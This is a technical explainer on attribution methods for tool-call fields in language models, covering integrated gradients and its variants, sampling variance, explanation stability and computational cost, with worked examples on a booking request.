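Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether they got lower scores than the original words. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores don't depend on whether a word was inserted, so their difference should be close to zero. It was about half of TokenSHAP's, which makes the result hard to rely on.

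## Integrated gradients: adding up sensitivities along a path

LIME and SHAP need only the target score for each altered text. Integrated gradients also needs the rate at which that score changes when the input changes very slightly. Computing this requires the model's weights, so the method works on open models and on models that an organisation runs itself, but not on a service that returns only text or probabilities.

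### Why a single gradient can miss a word

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Unlike a word such as "Friday", these numbers can change by any amount, however small. The gradient measures how fast the target score rises or falls as each number increases. After the model has computed the score, a second computation called the backward pass works back through the network and finds the gradients for every token at once.

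The quickest way to turn gradients into attribution scores is to multiply each number in a token's embedding by its gradient and add up the products. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their attribution scores, does this for the summed log-probability of multi-token answers, partly because the calculation takes only one forward and one backward pass.

This shortcut can miss an input's effect when the function saturates, or flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so the shortcut gives the input no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

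Fields that the model fills in confidently have the same problem. If "Friday" has probability p, a small rise in its logit raises the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. For log-probability the factor is 1 − p, which also shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Explaining the difference between the logits of "Friday" and "Thursday" instead avoids this, although other parts of the network can still saturate.

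### From one gradient to many

Integrated gradients measures the gradient at many points between the baseline and the real input, including the points where the output was still changing. For a target score F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of the i-th number in the input is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

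Here α marks the position on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the real input (α = 1). The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the formula multiplies it by the change in xᵢ. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so the score is 1, the full change in output.

This agreement is called completeness. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′) because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in F. Sundararajan and colleagues prove this for continuous functions that have a gradient almost everywhere.

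The function g(a, b) = ab shows how the method divides the total between two numbers. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2), the path runs through the points (α, 2α). The gradient for a is b, which averages 1 along the path, and a moves by 1, so its score is 1. The gradient for b is a, which averages 0.5, and b moves by 2, so its score is also 1. The scores add up to 2, the value of g(1, 2). Multiplying each number by its gradient at the end of the path would instead give each a score of 2, for a total of 4, twice the correct value.

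A program replaces the integral with a sum over m equal steps:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is a right-hand sum because it takes the gradient at the end of each step. With 4 steps, the program uses α = 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. These average 0.625 instead of 0.5, so a and b each get 1.25 and the total is 25% too high. With 20 steps, they each get 1.05, which is 5% too high. Taking the gradient in the middle of each step would give exactly 1 with any number of steps, but only because the gradients of this function change at a constant rate.

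Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), and they advise adding steps if it is further off. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system. This is the closest of their examples to slot filling because they scored the input words separately for each output token. For the German output "morgen", most of the score went to the input word "morning". If the total is wrong, the scores are inaccurate, but errors in individual scores can also cancel and leave the total correct.

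The method is closely related to SHAP. If T, M and F in the exact formula for the eight booking probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, integrated gradients gives 0.783 to "Friday", 0.183 to "Move … to" and −0.117 to "Thursday", which are exactly their Shapley values. A real model need not follow this formula when words are only partly present, so the two methods usually differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(a, b), the smaller of two numbers, with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The Shapley values are 0.5 each, but integrated gradients gives 1 to a and 0 to b, because a is the smaller number along the path and so determines the result. They consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

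They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that two later papers gave counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacements, each with a different set of axioms. These results support how the method divides a total, but someone still has to choose the baseline that determines the total.

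### The procedure for a field

To explain day = "Friday", a program can work as follows:

1. Let the model write the call, then find the tokens of the value, including the closing quotation mark.
2. Give the model the prompt, the prefix and the value as one text, and look up the embeddings.
3. Set a baseline that changes only the tokens that may receive scores, such as the customer's words. The prefix keeps its real embeddings, and so do the earlier tokens of the value, such as "Fri" when the model is predicting "day".
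4. At each point on the path, mix the two sets of embeddings. At α = 0.25 the mixture is one quarter real input and three quarters baseline. Run the model forward to get the target score and backward to get the gradients.
5. Average the gradients over all the points, multiply them by the difference between the real and baseline embeddings, and add up the products for each token.
6. Check the total against the change in the target score.

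If the target is log-probability, and the value has a probability of 0.90 with the real request and 0.10 with the baseline, the scores should add up to log(0.90/0.10), or about 2.20. Adding the scores for the pieces of a word gives the score for the whole word.

Step 3 keeps text fixed by giving it the same embeddings in the baseline and the real input, which is how Nguyen excluded the generated prefix. If a stands for the prefix in g = ab and stays at 1, the path runs from (1, 0) to (1, 2). Now b gets the whole score of 2 and a gets 0, although the product would be 0 if a were 0.

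*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) excludes text differently. It prompted Phi-3 models to classify a text as "Evaluation" or "Deployment", much like a field with two permitted values, and attributed the difference between the two logits. After 50 steps, the program set the gradients of the instruction tokens to zero. This gives the instructions no score, but if the path changed them along with the text, the remaining scores leave out part of the total. Keeping the instructions the same in the baseline avoids this problem.

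The sign of a score is also easy to lose. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, adds up the signed scores for each token but then reports the totals' absolute values as shares. In the booking example, absolute values would show that "Thursday" mattered but not whether it made "Friday" more or less likely.

### A baseline for missing words

A black image is a natural baseline for image models, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledge that an all-zero input is not valid text. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* replaces the user's words with a padding token, which normally fills unused space, or with an end-of-text token if the model has no padding token. It leaves the prompt template and its special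 tokens unchanged. Sarpong and Commey also list the average input and a random sample of training inputs, with the scores averaged over the sample.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a meaningful word. Where available, the mask token is a better choice, because models such as BERT learn to treat it as a missing word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, compared inputs made up entirely of mask tokens with inputs made up entirely of padding, looking for a neutral output of zero. With 50 tokens, the model's output was 0.08 for masks and 0.69 for padding. With a single token, there was little difference (1.36 and 1.40).

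The autoregressive (left-to-right) models that write most tool calls usually have no such token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion model's mask token as its baseline and points out that autoregressive models have never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. A low probability for "Friday" at an all-zero baseline might therefore be due more to the unusual input than to the missing day.

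A baseline made of real words avoids this problem, but only the words that differ between the baseline and the request can then get a score. If the baseline is "Move my Thursday booking to Monday", the only word that differs in the request is "Friday", so it gets the entire score. Every other word gets exactly zero, including "to", however much the model relied on it.

### Points that match no word

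Even with a good baseline, most points on the path are embeddings that don't correspond to any word. The point halfway between padding and "Friday", for example, doesn't represent a vaguer version of Friday, and the model never saw it in training. The gradient there may be a poor guide to how the model processes real text.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) therefore uses a path that stays closer to real words. Starting from the input word, the method looks for a similar word in the vocabulary, called an anchor. It adjusts the anchor's embedding so that each number lies between the corresponding numbers for the input word and the baseline, then repeats the search from the anchor. In tests on sentiment classifiers, the method did better than ordinary integrated gradients and three other gradient methods in eight of nine settings.

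How close the anchors are to the original word seems to matter little, though. On IMDB film reviews, Sanyal and Ren got about 90% of the improvement over the straight path with anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. For fields, close neighbours could even be a drawback. The words most similar to "Friday" are probably other days of the week, so the path might pass through a request for Saturday, which is evidence for a different value.

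Uniform discretized integrated gradients, the variant by Sinha Roy and Kundu, marks evenly spaced points on the straight line and picks an anchor near each one, which keeps the path close to the line. On one set of film reviews, its median completeness error for BERT was 26%, compared with 44% for the earlier discretized method. But it also used the mask token instead of padding as the baseline, and its figures for ordinary integrated gradients on that dataset match those Sanyal and Ren had obtained with padding, so the comparison changes both the path and the baseline.

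The next table compares results from all three papers for the same kind of model (DistilBERT) and the same dataset (SST2, sentences from film reviews). The last column gives the average change in the log-probability of the predicted sentiment after masking the 20% of words with the highest scores. Lower values are better.

| Method | Baseline | Source | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
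| Ordinary | Padding | Sanyal and Ren | −0.95 |
| Discretized | Padding | Sanyal and Ren | −1.26 |
| Uniform discretized | Mask | Sinha Roy and Kundu | −1.65 |
| Discretized | Mask | Enguehard | −1.69 |
| Ordinary | Mask | Enguehard | −1.96 |
| Sequential | Mask | Enguehard | −2.02 |

The results come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little. But changing the baseline improves the ordinary method more than any change of path does, and with the mask token it does better than both discretized versions. Enguehard tested both baselines and also found that the mask token greatly improved the ordinary method.

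Sinha Roy and Kundu ran one test that is closer to slot filling, in which BERT selects an answer from a passage by marking its first and last tokens. When they masked the highest-scoring half of the tokens, the probability of the correct first token fell by 0.742 with their method, 0.732 with ordinary integrated gradients and 0.724 with the earlier discretized method. These differences are too small to give much reason to use a more complicated path to explain a field.

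### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard worries that the ordinary method, by moving every word at once, can produce a mixture with a very different meaning from the original sentence. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word from its baseline to its real embedding while keeping the others fixed, then does the same for the next word. It did better than the ordinary method in most of the tests.

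Each word now has its own path, so completeness applies to each word separately. Before a final rescaling, a word's score equals the target score for the full sentence minus the target score with that word masked. This is the leave-one-out score, which a program can compute without gradients by running the model once more for each word. The rescaling divides every score in a sentence by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. Apart from approximation error, the good results are therefore evidence for leave-one-out, which Enguehard's comparison did not include.

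The sequential method also has the weaknesses of leave-one-out, including low scores for information that appears twice. For g = ab, it gives a and b a score of 2 each, so the scores add up to 4 when the output is 2.

### When the model switches experts

Completeness can fail badly in mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models. These models have many versions, called experts, of some parts of the network. For each token, a router selects a few experts and assigns each a weight. These weights change smoothly with the input, but the selection changes in jumps.

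Gradients don't capture jumps in the target score. Suppose the target score is 0 along the first half of the path and 1 along the second. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the attribution scores add up to 0 even though the target score rose by 1, and taking smaller steps doesn't fix this.

Nguyen tested this on 60 of the short questions given to OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, using all-zero embeddings as the baseline. The completeness error is the difference between the sum of the attribution scores and the change in the target score, as a percentage of that change. When the router chose experts again at each point on the path, the median error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200.

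Nguyen then froze the selection, so that every point used the experts chosen for the real input and only their weights could vary. The median error was now 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Freezing reduced the error for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200. The same program was accurate to within one part in 100,000 on a simple linear model, so a programming error is an unlikely cause.

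Freezing also changes what the scores measure, because they leave out any influence "Friday" has on the output by causing different experts to run. An error of 17% is still well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues treat as acceptable. Smaller trials with Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B showed the same general pattern, in which errors were large and erratic under normal routing and did not converge cleanly when the selection was frozen. The ranking of the words can still be useful when the total is incomplete, since Nguyen's rankings did better than random ones in most deletion tests.

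The results differed for Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model, which starts from masked positions and gradually fills them in. It also makes abrupt choices about which positions to fill first, but Nguyen's program recorded these choices during generation and replayed them unchanged. The base version's error fell from 97% with one step to 26% with 128 and 18% with 256. The version trained to follow instructions reached 13% with 2,048 steps, with small rises along the way. The two kinds of model differ in many other ways, so Nguyen compares only how their errors change with more steps, not how large the errors are.

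Diffusion models also allow explanations of intermediate stages. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes separate scores for each stage of generation, using a masked prompt as the baseline. For a field, these scores could show when during generation a word in the request began to make the final value more likely.

### Alternatives for autoregressive models

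*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) argues that gradients miss too much in models that write from left to right. One of its examples is ReLU(a + b − 2), with a path from the baseline (−1, −1) to the input (0, 0). The function is zero along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives both a and b a score of zero, yet raising a to 2.1 while b stays at 0 would produce an output of 0.1. Zero is the correct total for this path, since the output doesn't change. The example shows only that the method explains the difference in output between the baseline and the input, not what would happen beyond the input.

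HETA combines three measurements for each token i:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

M measures how much information attention can carry from the token to the position of the prediction, as a share of the total for all tokens. S measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. I measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift when the token is masked. The main experiments set β and γ to 0.5. When a value spans several tokens, the method adds up the scores from each position.

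Curvature should help when words act together, as a and b do in g = ab. But Pramanik and colleagues' formula for estimating it measures only how changes within one token's embedding interact. If a and b were two tokens, the formula would assign each a curvature of zero and miss their interaction. HETA's scores also can't be negative, so they could not show that "Thursday" made "Friday" less likely. They add up to the change in log-probability only approximately, under assumptions that include weak interactions between tokens.

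The reported results strongly favour HETA, though most of them come from free text. With GPT-J on passages containing distracting sentences, HETA scored 10.3 on a faithfulness measure, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients. The difference was much smaller, 0.60 against 0.52, on a more conventional test that deletes the highest-scoring tokens first, using the same model and dataset. In a small tool-use test, Pramanik and colleagues passed only the highest-scoring tokens of a text snippet to the tool call. Compared with passing the whole snippet, this raised the share of correct top results by 4.1 points with HETA's scores and by 1.1 points with integrated gradients. The tool-use test measures how well the scores pick out useful text, not whether they explain the value of an argument.

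Another test joined an irrelevant story to a science passage and asked a question that only the passage answered. The measure is the share of attribution on important tokens in the passage minus the share on the story. Since HETA's attribution scores are never negative, this difference cannot exceed 1, but HETA's reported results range from 4.25 to 5.10. They must use a different scale from the definition, which makes the size of HETA's advantage hard to judge.

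Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, go back to a single gradient and measure its length for each token. One version targets the logit of a chosen token, a second the whole distribution over next tokens, and a third the model's confidence. In tests on six language models and two datasets, the second and third versions did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings. Neither of these two versions targets a particular value, so a high score for "to" could show that the word affected the prediction, but not that it favoured "Friday" over "Thursday".

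## How much the explanations vary

The explanation of a field can change for several reasons. LIME and SHAP usually draw masks at random, so a second run may give different scores. A service that returns only text may answer the same input differently each time. Customers word the same request in different ways, and developers retrain or replace their models. The table shows which methods each of these affects.

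| Source of variation | LIME and sampled SHAP | Integrated gradients | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masks | Yes | No | No |
| Randomly sampled answers | If the service returns only text | No | If the service returns only text |
| Small edits to the input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice of method also adds variation, since two methods can score the same words differently. Nearly all measurements of these effects come from classifiers, not generated fields.

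### Random masks and random answers

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the estimate and the value it would reach with unlimited samples. It shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) proves this for a modified version of Kernel SHAP whose estimates are correct on average. The standard version is harder to analyse, but in 250 runs on a prediction from census data it had almost no bias and varied less than the modified version, so the paper recommends the standard version.

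Suppose "to" has a true score of 0.20 and "booking" 0.18, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.03. The difference between the estimates then has a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.03²), or 0.042. If the errors follow a normal distribution with cumulative function Φ, the chance that a run ranks the words in the wrong order is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.20-0.18}{0.042}\right) = \Phi(-0.47) \approx 0.32$$

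Using four times as many samples reduces each standard error to 0.015 and the chance of ranking the two words in the wrong order to about 17%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 12 times the original number of samples, which is a lot of computation to rank two minor words.

Covert and Lee also propose following each random mask with its opposite. For example, after measuring a text that keeps only "Friday", the program would measure the text that removes only "Friday". In their experiments, this gave more accurate scores for the same number of model runs. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable but not more accurate.

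The variation can be severe on text. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran Kernel SHAP on BERT classifiers with five seeds, using 500 restaurant reviews and 500 pairs of sentences, and compared the word rankings from different seeds.

| Masks per explanation | Rank correlation, reviews | Shared top-five words, reviews | Rank correlation, sentence pairs | Shared top-five words, sentence pairs |
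|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 |

With 200 masks, two explanations of the same review shared on average only about one of their top five words. Permutation sampling was more stable, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.75 from 25 random orders, but each order needs a model run for every token. The size of the score differences was a poor guide to how stable the ranking was. With 25 masks, the mean squared difference on reviews rounded to zero even though the rankings were almost unrelated.

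Explanations were worse for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues argue that single words and short phrases can have a large effect on a label, and that a longer text has many more of them, so a random sample of masks is more likely to miss some of the combinations that matter. The prompt for a tool call can contain thousands of tokens. Scoring whole messages or phrases instead of tokens reduces the number of features and should help for the same reason.

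Random answers add a similar error when a service returns only text. If the true probability of "Friday" is about 0.5, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of 0.11, and the difference between two such estimates has one of 0.16. An effect of 0.10 would be lost in the noise. (Reusing stored answers removes the variation from view but leaves the error in place.)

Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline gives the same scores on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences. Any error from taking too few steps also repeats, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

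### Telling a real ranking from a tie

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) gives a test for whether the top-ranked feature really has the highest score. In the simplest case, where the runner-up is the closest competitor, the test divides the difference between the two scores by its standard error. The result must be at least 1.96 to pass at an error rate of 5%. For "to" and "booking" it is 0.47, so the two words should count as tied. If the top feature passes, the test moves on to the second feature, and so on until one fails.

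The test was tried on SHAP scores for neural networks that classify rows of tables. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, it typically confirmed only the top one or two ranks. For more than a quarter of the inputs, it could not confirm even the top feature at the 5% error rate.

The same calculation estimates how many samples it would take to separate features i and j:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{\phi_i - \phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

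φ is a feature's score and σ is the standard deviation of a single sample. If the standard errors of 0.03 came from 100 samples per word, then σ is 0.3 and n is about 1,730 for each word. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a margin of perhaps 10%, since a result right at the threshold could easily miss it. Their sampling program uses this formula to take more samples when scores are close. In one census example, marital status led by so much that the initial 100 samples were enough for it. A field often has one dominant word, such as "Friday", and a program can confirm that word with few samples and leave the minor ones tied.

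### Small edits to the input

The largest of these studies on small edits, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compared encoder classifiers, which read the whole text at once and output a label, with decoder models, which write text from left to right. The decoders received the task as a prompt, and the program read the probabilities of the permitted labels, much as it would for a field with a short list of values.

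The researchers used leave-one-out to explain 200 texts from each of three datasets: short film-review snippets, news items and full film reviews. They then edited each text in six ways:

- swapping neighbouring characters
- deleting characters
- replacing words with synonyms
- deleting words
- shuffling nearby words
- translating the text into German and back

They applied each edit at three severity settings, which gave 64,800 cases across six models. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the top-scored word changed.

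| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same | Labels that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.475 | 0.471 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 0.465 | 0.465 | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.147 | 0.125 | 96.1% |
| Llama 8B | 0.150 | 0.133 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 0.105 | 96.8% |
| Llama 70B | 0.083 | 0.075 | 98.5% |

The encoders averaged 0.470 and the decoders 0.125, which is 73% lower. Changed predictions do not explain the gap (see the third column). BERT kept its label in 99% of cases, yet its top word changed in almost half of them. The top five words also varied less in decoders, with an average overlap of 0.85 to 0.89, compared with 0.60 to 0.62 for encoders (1 means identical sets).

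Flip rates depended heavily on the kind of edit. Deleting words gave rates of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders, while synonyms and back-translation gave 0.03 or less for both. Some flips after deletion are unavoidable because the edit sometimes removes the top word itself. Averaged over the three severities used (5%, 10% and 20%), that would happen in up to about 12% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes architecture with size. Their smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as their largest encoder, so they can't tell whether architecture or size made the explanations steadier.

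Two details of the measure could also widen the gap. As written, the formula compares the position of the top word, so deleting an earlier word would count as a flip even if the same word stayed on top. The program also breaks ties for the highest score by picking the leftmost word. If a model is so confident that removing any one word makes no measurable difference, every word ties and the program picks the first word both times, which counts as perfect stability. Checking that the label stayed the same doesn't rule this out, and the paper doesn't report how often ties occurred.

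The study tested LIME only on BERT, using 180 film-review cases. LIME's flip rate was 0.744, compared with 0.589 for leave-one-out on the same cases. Some of the difference may come from LIME's random masks, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the edits. The study has no results for SHAP or integrated gradients. The low decoder figures therefore apply only to leave-one-out on classification, and Zhang and colleagues warn that extraction and open-ended generation may behave differently.

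### When a changed explanation is correct

A flip may be a fault of the explanation method, or it may correctly show that the model now uses the text differently. The booking example is the second case. Deleting "Thursday" from the request lowers the probability of "Friday" only from 0.95 to 0.90, so the field keeps its value. But the leave-one-out score of "Move … to" falls from 0.55 to 0, because those words matter only when the request names both days.

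The first check is to repeat the explanation on the unedited request with a new seed. If the scores vary as much as they did after the edit, random masks are enough to explain the change. If they don't, the next check is the gap between the top two words, since a tiny change in the model can reverse a near-tie. If neither check explains a large change, the next step is to remove each of the two words separately from the original and edited requests and compare the four probabilities. If these show the same reversal as the scores, the explanation correctly describes how the model responds to deletions.

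Zhang and colleagues used leave-one-out, which has no random masks, on a deterministic model, so randomness can't explain the flips in their study. The flips come from real changes in the model's probability when words are missing, although its responses to broken text may be a poor guide to how it processes complete text.

### Retraining

A retrained model may reach the same answers in a different way. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed between runs. It found that models with statistically equivalent accuracy could have noticeably different explanations. A simpler classifier based on 19 features of the text, such as the number of adjectives, was slightly less accurate but gave the same explanation every time, because its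 training always reached the same solution.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied what affects the size of this variation. They also trained 200 models per task, and kept only the models with equivalent accuracy and the texts that all of those models labelled the same way. They scored the words with layer-wise relevance propagation, a deterministic method, and measured how well each model's scores correlated with the average of the other models' scores.

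In one artificial task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. The explanations were almost identical across models because they all picked out the name. Replacing "James" with random words made the second label depend only on the absence of "John", and the correlation between the models' explanations for that label fell to about 0.7. Empty fields pose a similar problem because they also depend on something being absent. The type of task had the largest effect overall. Stability differed significantly between sorting scientific abstracts and sorting news articles, probably because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary.

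*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable when features carry the same information. For example, if travel requests always give both a city and its airport code, one training run might produce a model that relies more on "Paris", and another an equally accurate model that relies more on "CDG". A faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other. The only way to keep it the same without being wrong about one model is to leave the two features tied, which means not ranking every feature.

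Averaging SHAP scores over many retrained models produces such ties, and Caraker and colleagues recommend it. But their theorem concerns a feature's importance across a whole dataset, and their survey, which found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, is not evidence about individual fields. Averaging also wouldn't show what the model that made a booking error relied on. That model relied on "CDG" when it wrote the field, even if the other models would have relied on "Paris".

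*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead fixes, before training, the baseline and the set of concepts that can receive scores. Different runs then calculate attributions in the same way, but the models can still have different parameters. A deployed system is more likely to move to a new model version than to the same model trained with a new seed. An explanation saved before such a change should not substitute for one made afterwards, even if the field still has the same value.

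### Disagreement between methods

Of the people interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. Neely, Schouten and colleagues measured such disagreement in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), using DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and 500 texts from each of five datasets. They used Kendall's τ, which compares how two methods order each pair of words and ranges from −1 to 1. For LIME and integrated gradients, τ was 0.11 on long film reviews, 0.29 on short ones, and in between on the other three datasets. If there are no ties, the two methods put 55% of word pairs in the same order on the long reviews and 64% on the short ones, compared with 50% expected by chance.

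Integrated gradients agreed better with Grad-SHAP, at 0.39 to 0.55. Grad-SHAP is an approximation to SHAP based on integrated gradients, so this agreement mostly reflects a shared calculation. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention-based explanations by how well they agree with other methods. Part of the disagreement with LIME may also be sampling error, since LIME used 1,000 masks per text. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Kernel SHAP needed more than that for repeated runs to agree even moderately.

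These results are from older classifiers, but generative models have the same problem. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a version of integrated gradients to rank alternative written explanations for answers to 10,880 commonsense questions. The two methods ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time. Training a model to improve its scores on one method also did little to improve its scores on the other.

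Such disagreement doesn't show that either method is wrong. In the booking example, leave-one-out and SHAP gave "Thursday" scores of opposite sign with no sampling error at all. Sarpong and Commey propose checking four things in order:

1. Do both methods explain the same target score, using the same features?
2. Do they use the same baseline and treat missing features in the same way?
3. How large is each method's approximation error, compared with a run that uses many more samples or steps?
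4. If the first three match, do the methods still disagree?

A disagreement is substantive only if it reaches the last step. For a field, the first check rules out many comparisons, such as comparing SHAP on log-odds with integrated gradients on log-probability.

The explanation method can determine which model seems more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped before and after fine-tuning. InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 with one gradient-based method (0.777 against 0.699) but less stable with another (0.643 against 0.690). Although the study used images rather than text, it gives good reason to limit Zhang and colleagues' comparison of models to leave-one-out, since LIME or SHAP might rank the same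 models differently.

### What to report for a field

A single ranking from LIME or sampled SHAP is not enough. Suppose a program explains day = "Friday" 25 times with different seeds, and the scores of "to" and "booking" average 0.20 and 0.18, each with a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs. The standard error of each average is 0.15/√25 = 0.03. Two standard errors on either side give overlapping intervals of 0.14 to 0.26 for "to" and 0.12 to 0.24 for "booking".

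Each interval shows how precise one score is, but the ranking depends on the differences between scores. Scores from the same run share masks, so their errors may be related. The program should therefore calculate the difference between two words' scores in each run and then average those differences. If the interval for the average difference includes zero, the report should list the two words as tied. For example, it might rank "Friday" first, with "to" and "booking" tied for second.

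Sarpong and Commey's checklist also includes the number of samples, the random seeds and an estimate of the variance. Repeating integrated gradients adds no information, but doubling the number of steps shows whether the scores have settled. When a service returns only text, the report should give the number of answers used for each estimate, and each repeat of the explanation should use new answers.

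These intervals cover only random error for one model and one request. To test whether small edits change the explanation, the program can explain a few versions of the request that should leave the day unchanged, such as one with "please" added or a typo in "booking". It should count a change in ranking only when one word moves ahead of another by more than the sampling error, since tied words will change places by chance. The program should report the results next to the original scores, along with the values the model gave for each version of the request and the model version used.

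## What the explanations cost

Explaining one field can take twenty runs of the model or a million, depending mainly on the method and the number of features.

### Counting the runs

Leave-one-out runs the model once on the complete input and once without each feature, so n features take n + 1 runs. Exact Shapley values take one run for every combination of features, or 2ⁿ runs. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, the user chooses the number of masks. Integrated gradients takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass at each step of its path, however many features there are.

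Suppose a request has 20 features and the model has filled in 8 fields.

| Method | Forward passes for all 8 fields | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 21 | 0 |
| LIME or Kernel SHAP, 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 400 |

Assuming ten forward passes per second, leave-one-out would take about 2 seconds, 1,000 masks would take 100 seconds, and exact Shapley values would take 29 hours.

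The first three methods would need just as many runs for a single field. With fixed-output scoring, one forward pass gives the probability of every token in the original output, so the program can add up the log-probabilities for each field separately. These scores measure direct effects, because the earlier fields are held fixed.

With integrated gradients, the fields can share a path if the baseline changes only the customer's words. The same 50 forward passes then serve all the fields, but each backward pass gives the gradients of only one target score, so 8 fields need 8 × 50 = 400 backward passes. A backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass when the program needs gradients for the input but not for the model's weights. It also takes more memory, because the program has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass.

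Some ways to speed up the explanations don't change the scores. In a left-to-right model, the calculations for a token depend only on the text up to that point, so if a 2,000-token schema comes before the customer's request, the program can process the schema once and reuse the results for every mask. It would have to process the schema again for each mask if the request came first. The program can also run many masks in parallel, because they don't depend on each other's results.

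### Writing the answer again

Generating text is slower than scoring it because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. Scoring an 80-token tool call takes one forward pass, while writing it takes about 80. For 1,000 masks, that is about 80,000 passes instead of 1,000, although each generation pass is smaller because the model reuses its work on the earlier text.

Reasoning adds much more. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the call, 1,000 masks require about 2.1 million generated tokens. A program can avoid this by keeping the original reasoning fixed, but the scores then leave out any influence that passes through the reasoning. If a service hides the reasoning and returns only text, the program has to generate everything again, and it needs several answers per mask to estimate a probability. With 20 answers per mask, the total is about 42 million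 tokens. (Scoring the answers by text similarity adds little, since the similarity models are small.)

*TextGenSHAP* measured how long regeneration takes in 2023, using short answers to questions about ten documents. With 100 random orders, permutation sampling took 20.3 hours per question for the T5-XXL model on a single GPU. Scoring the documents first and splitting only the important ones reduced this to about 2 hours at the strictest threshold tested.

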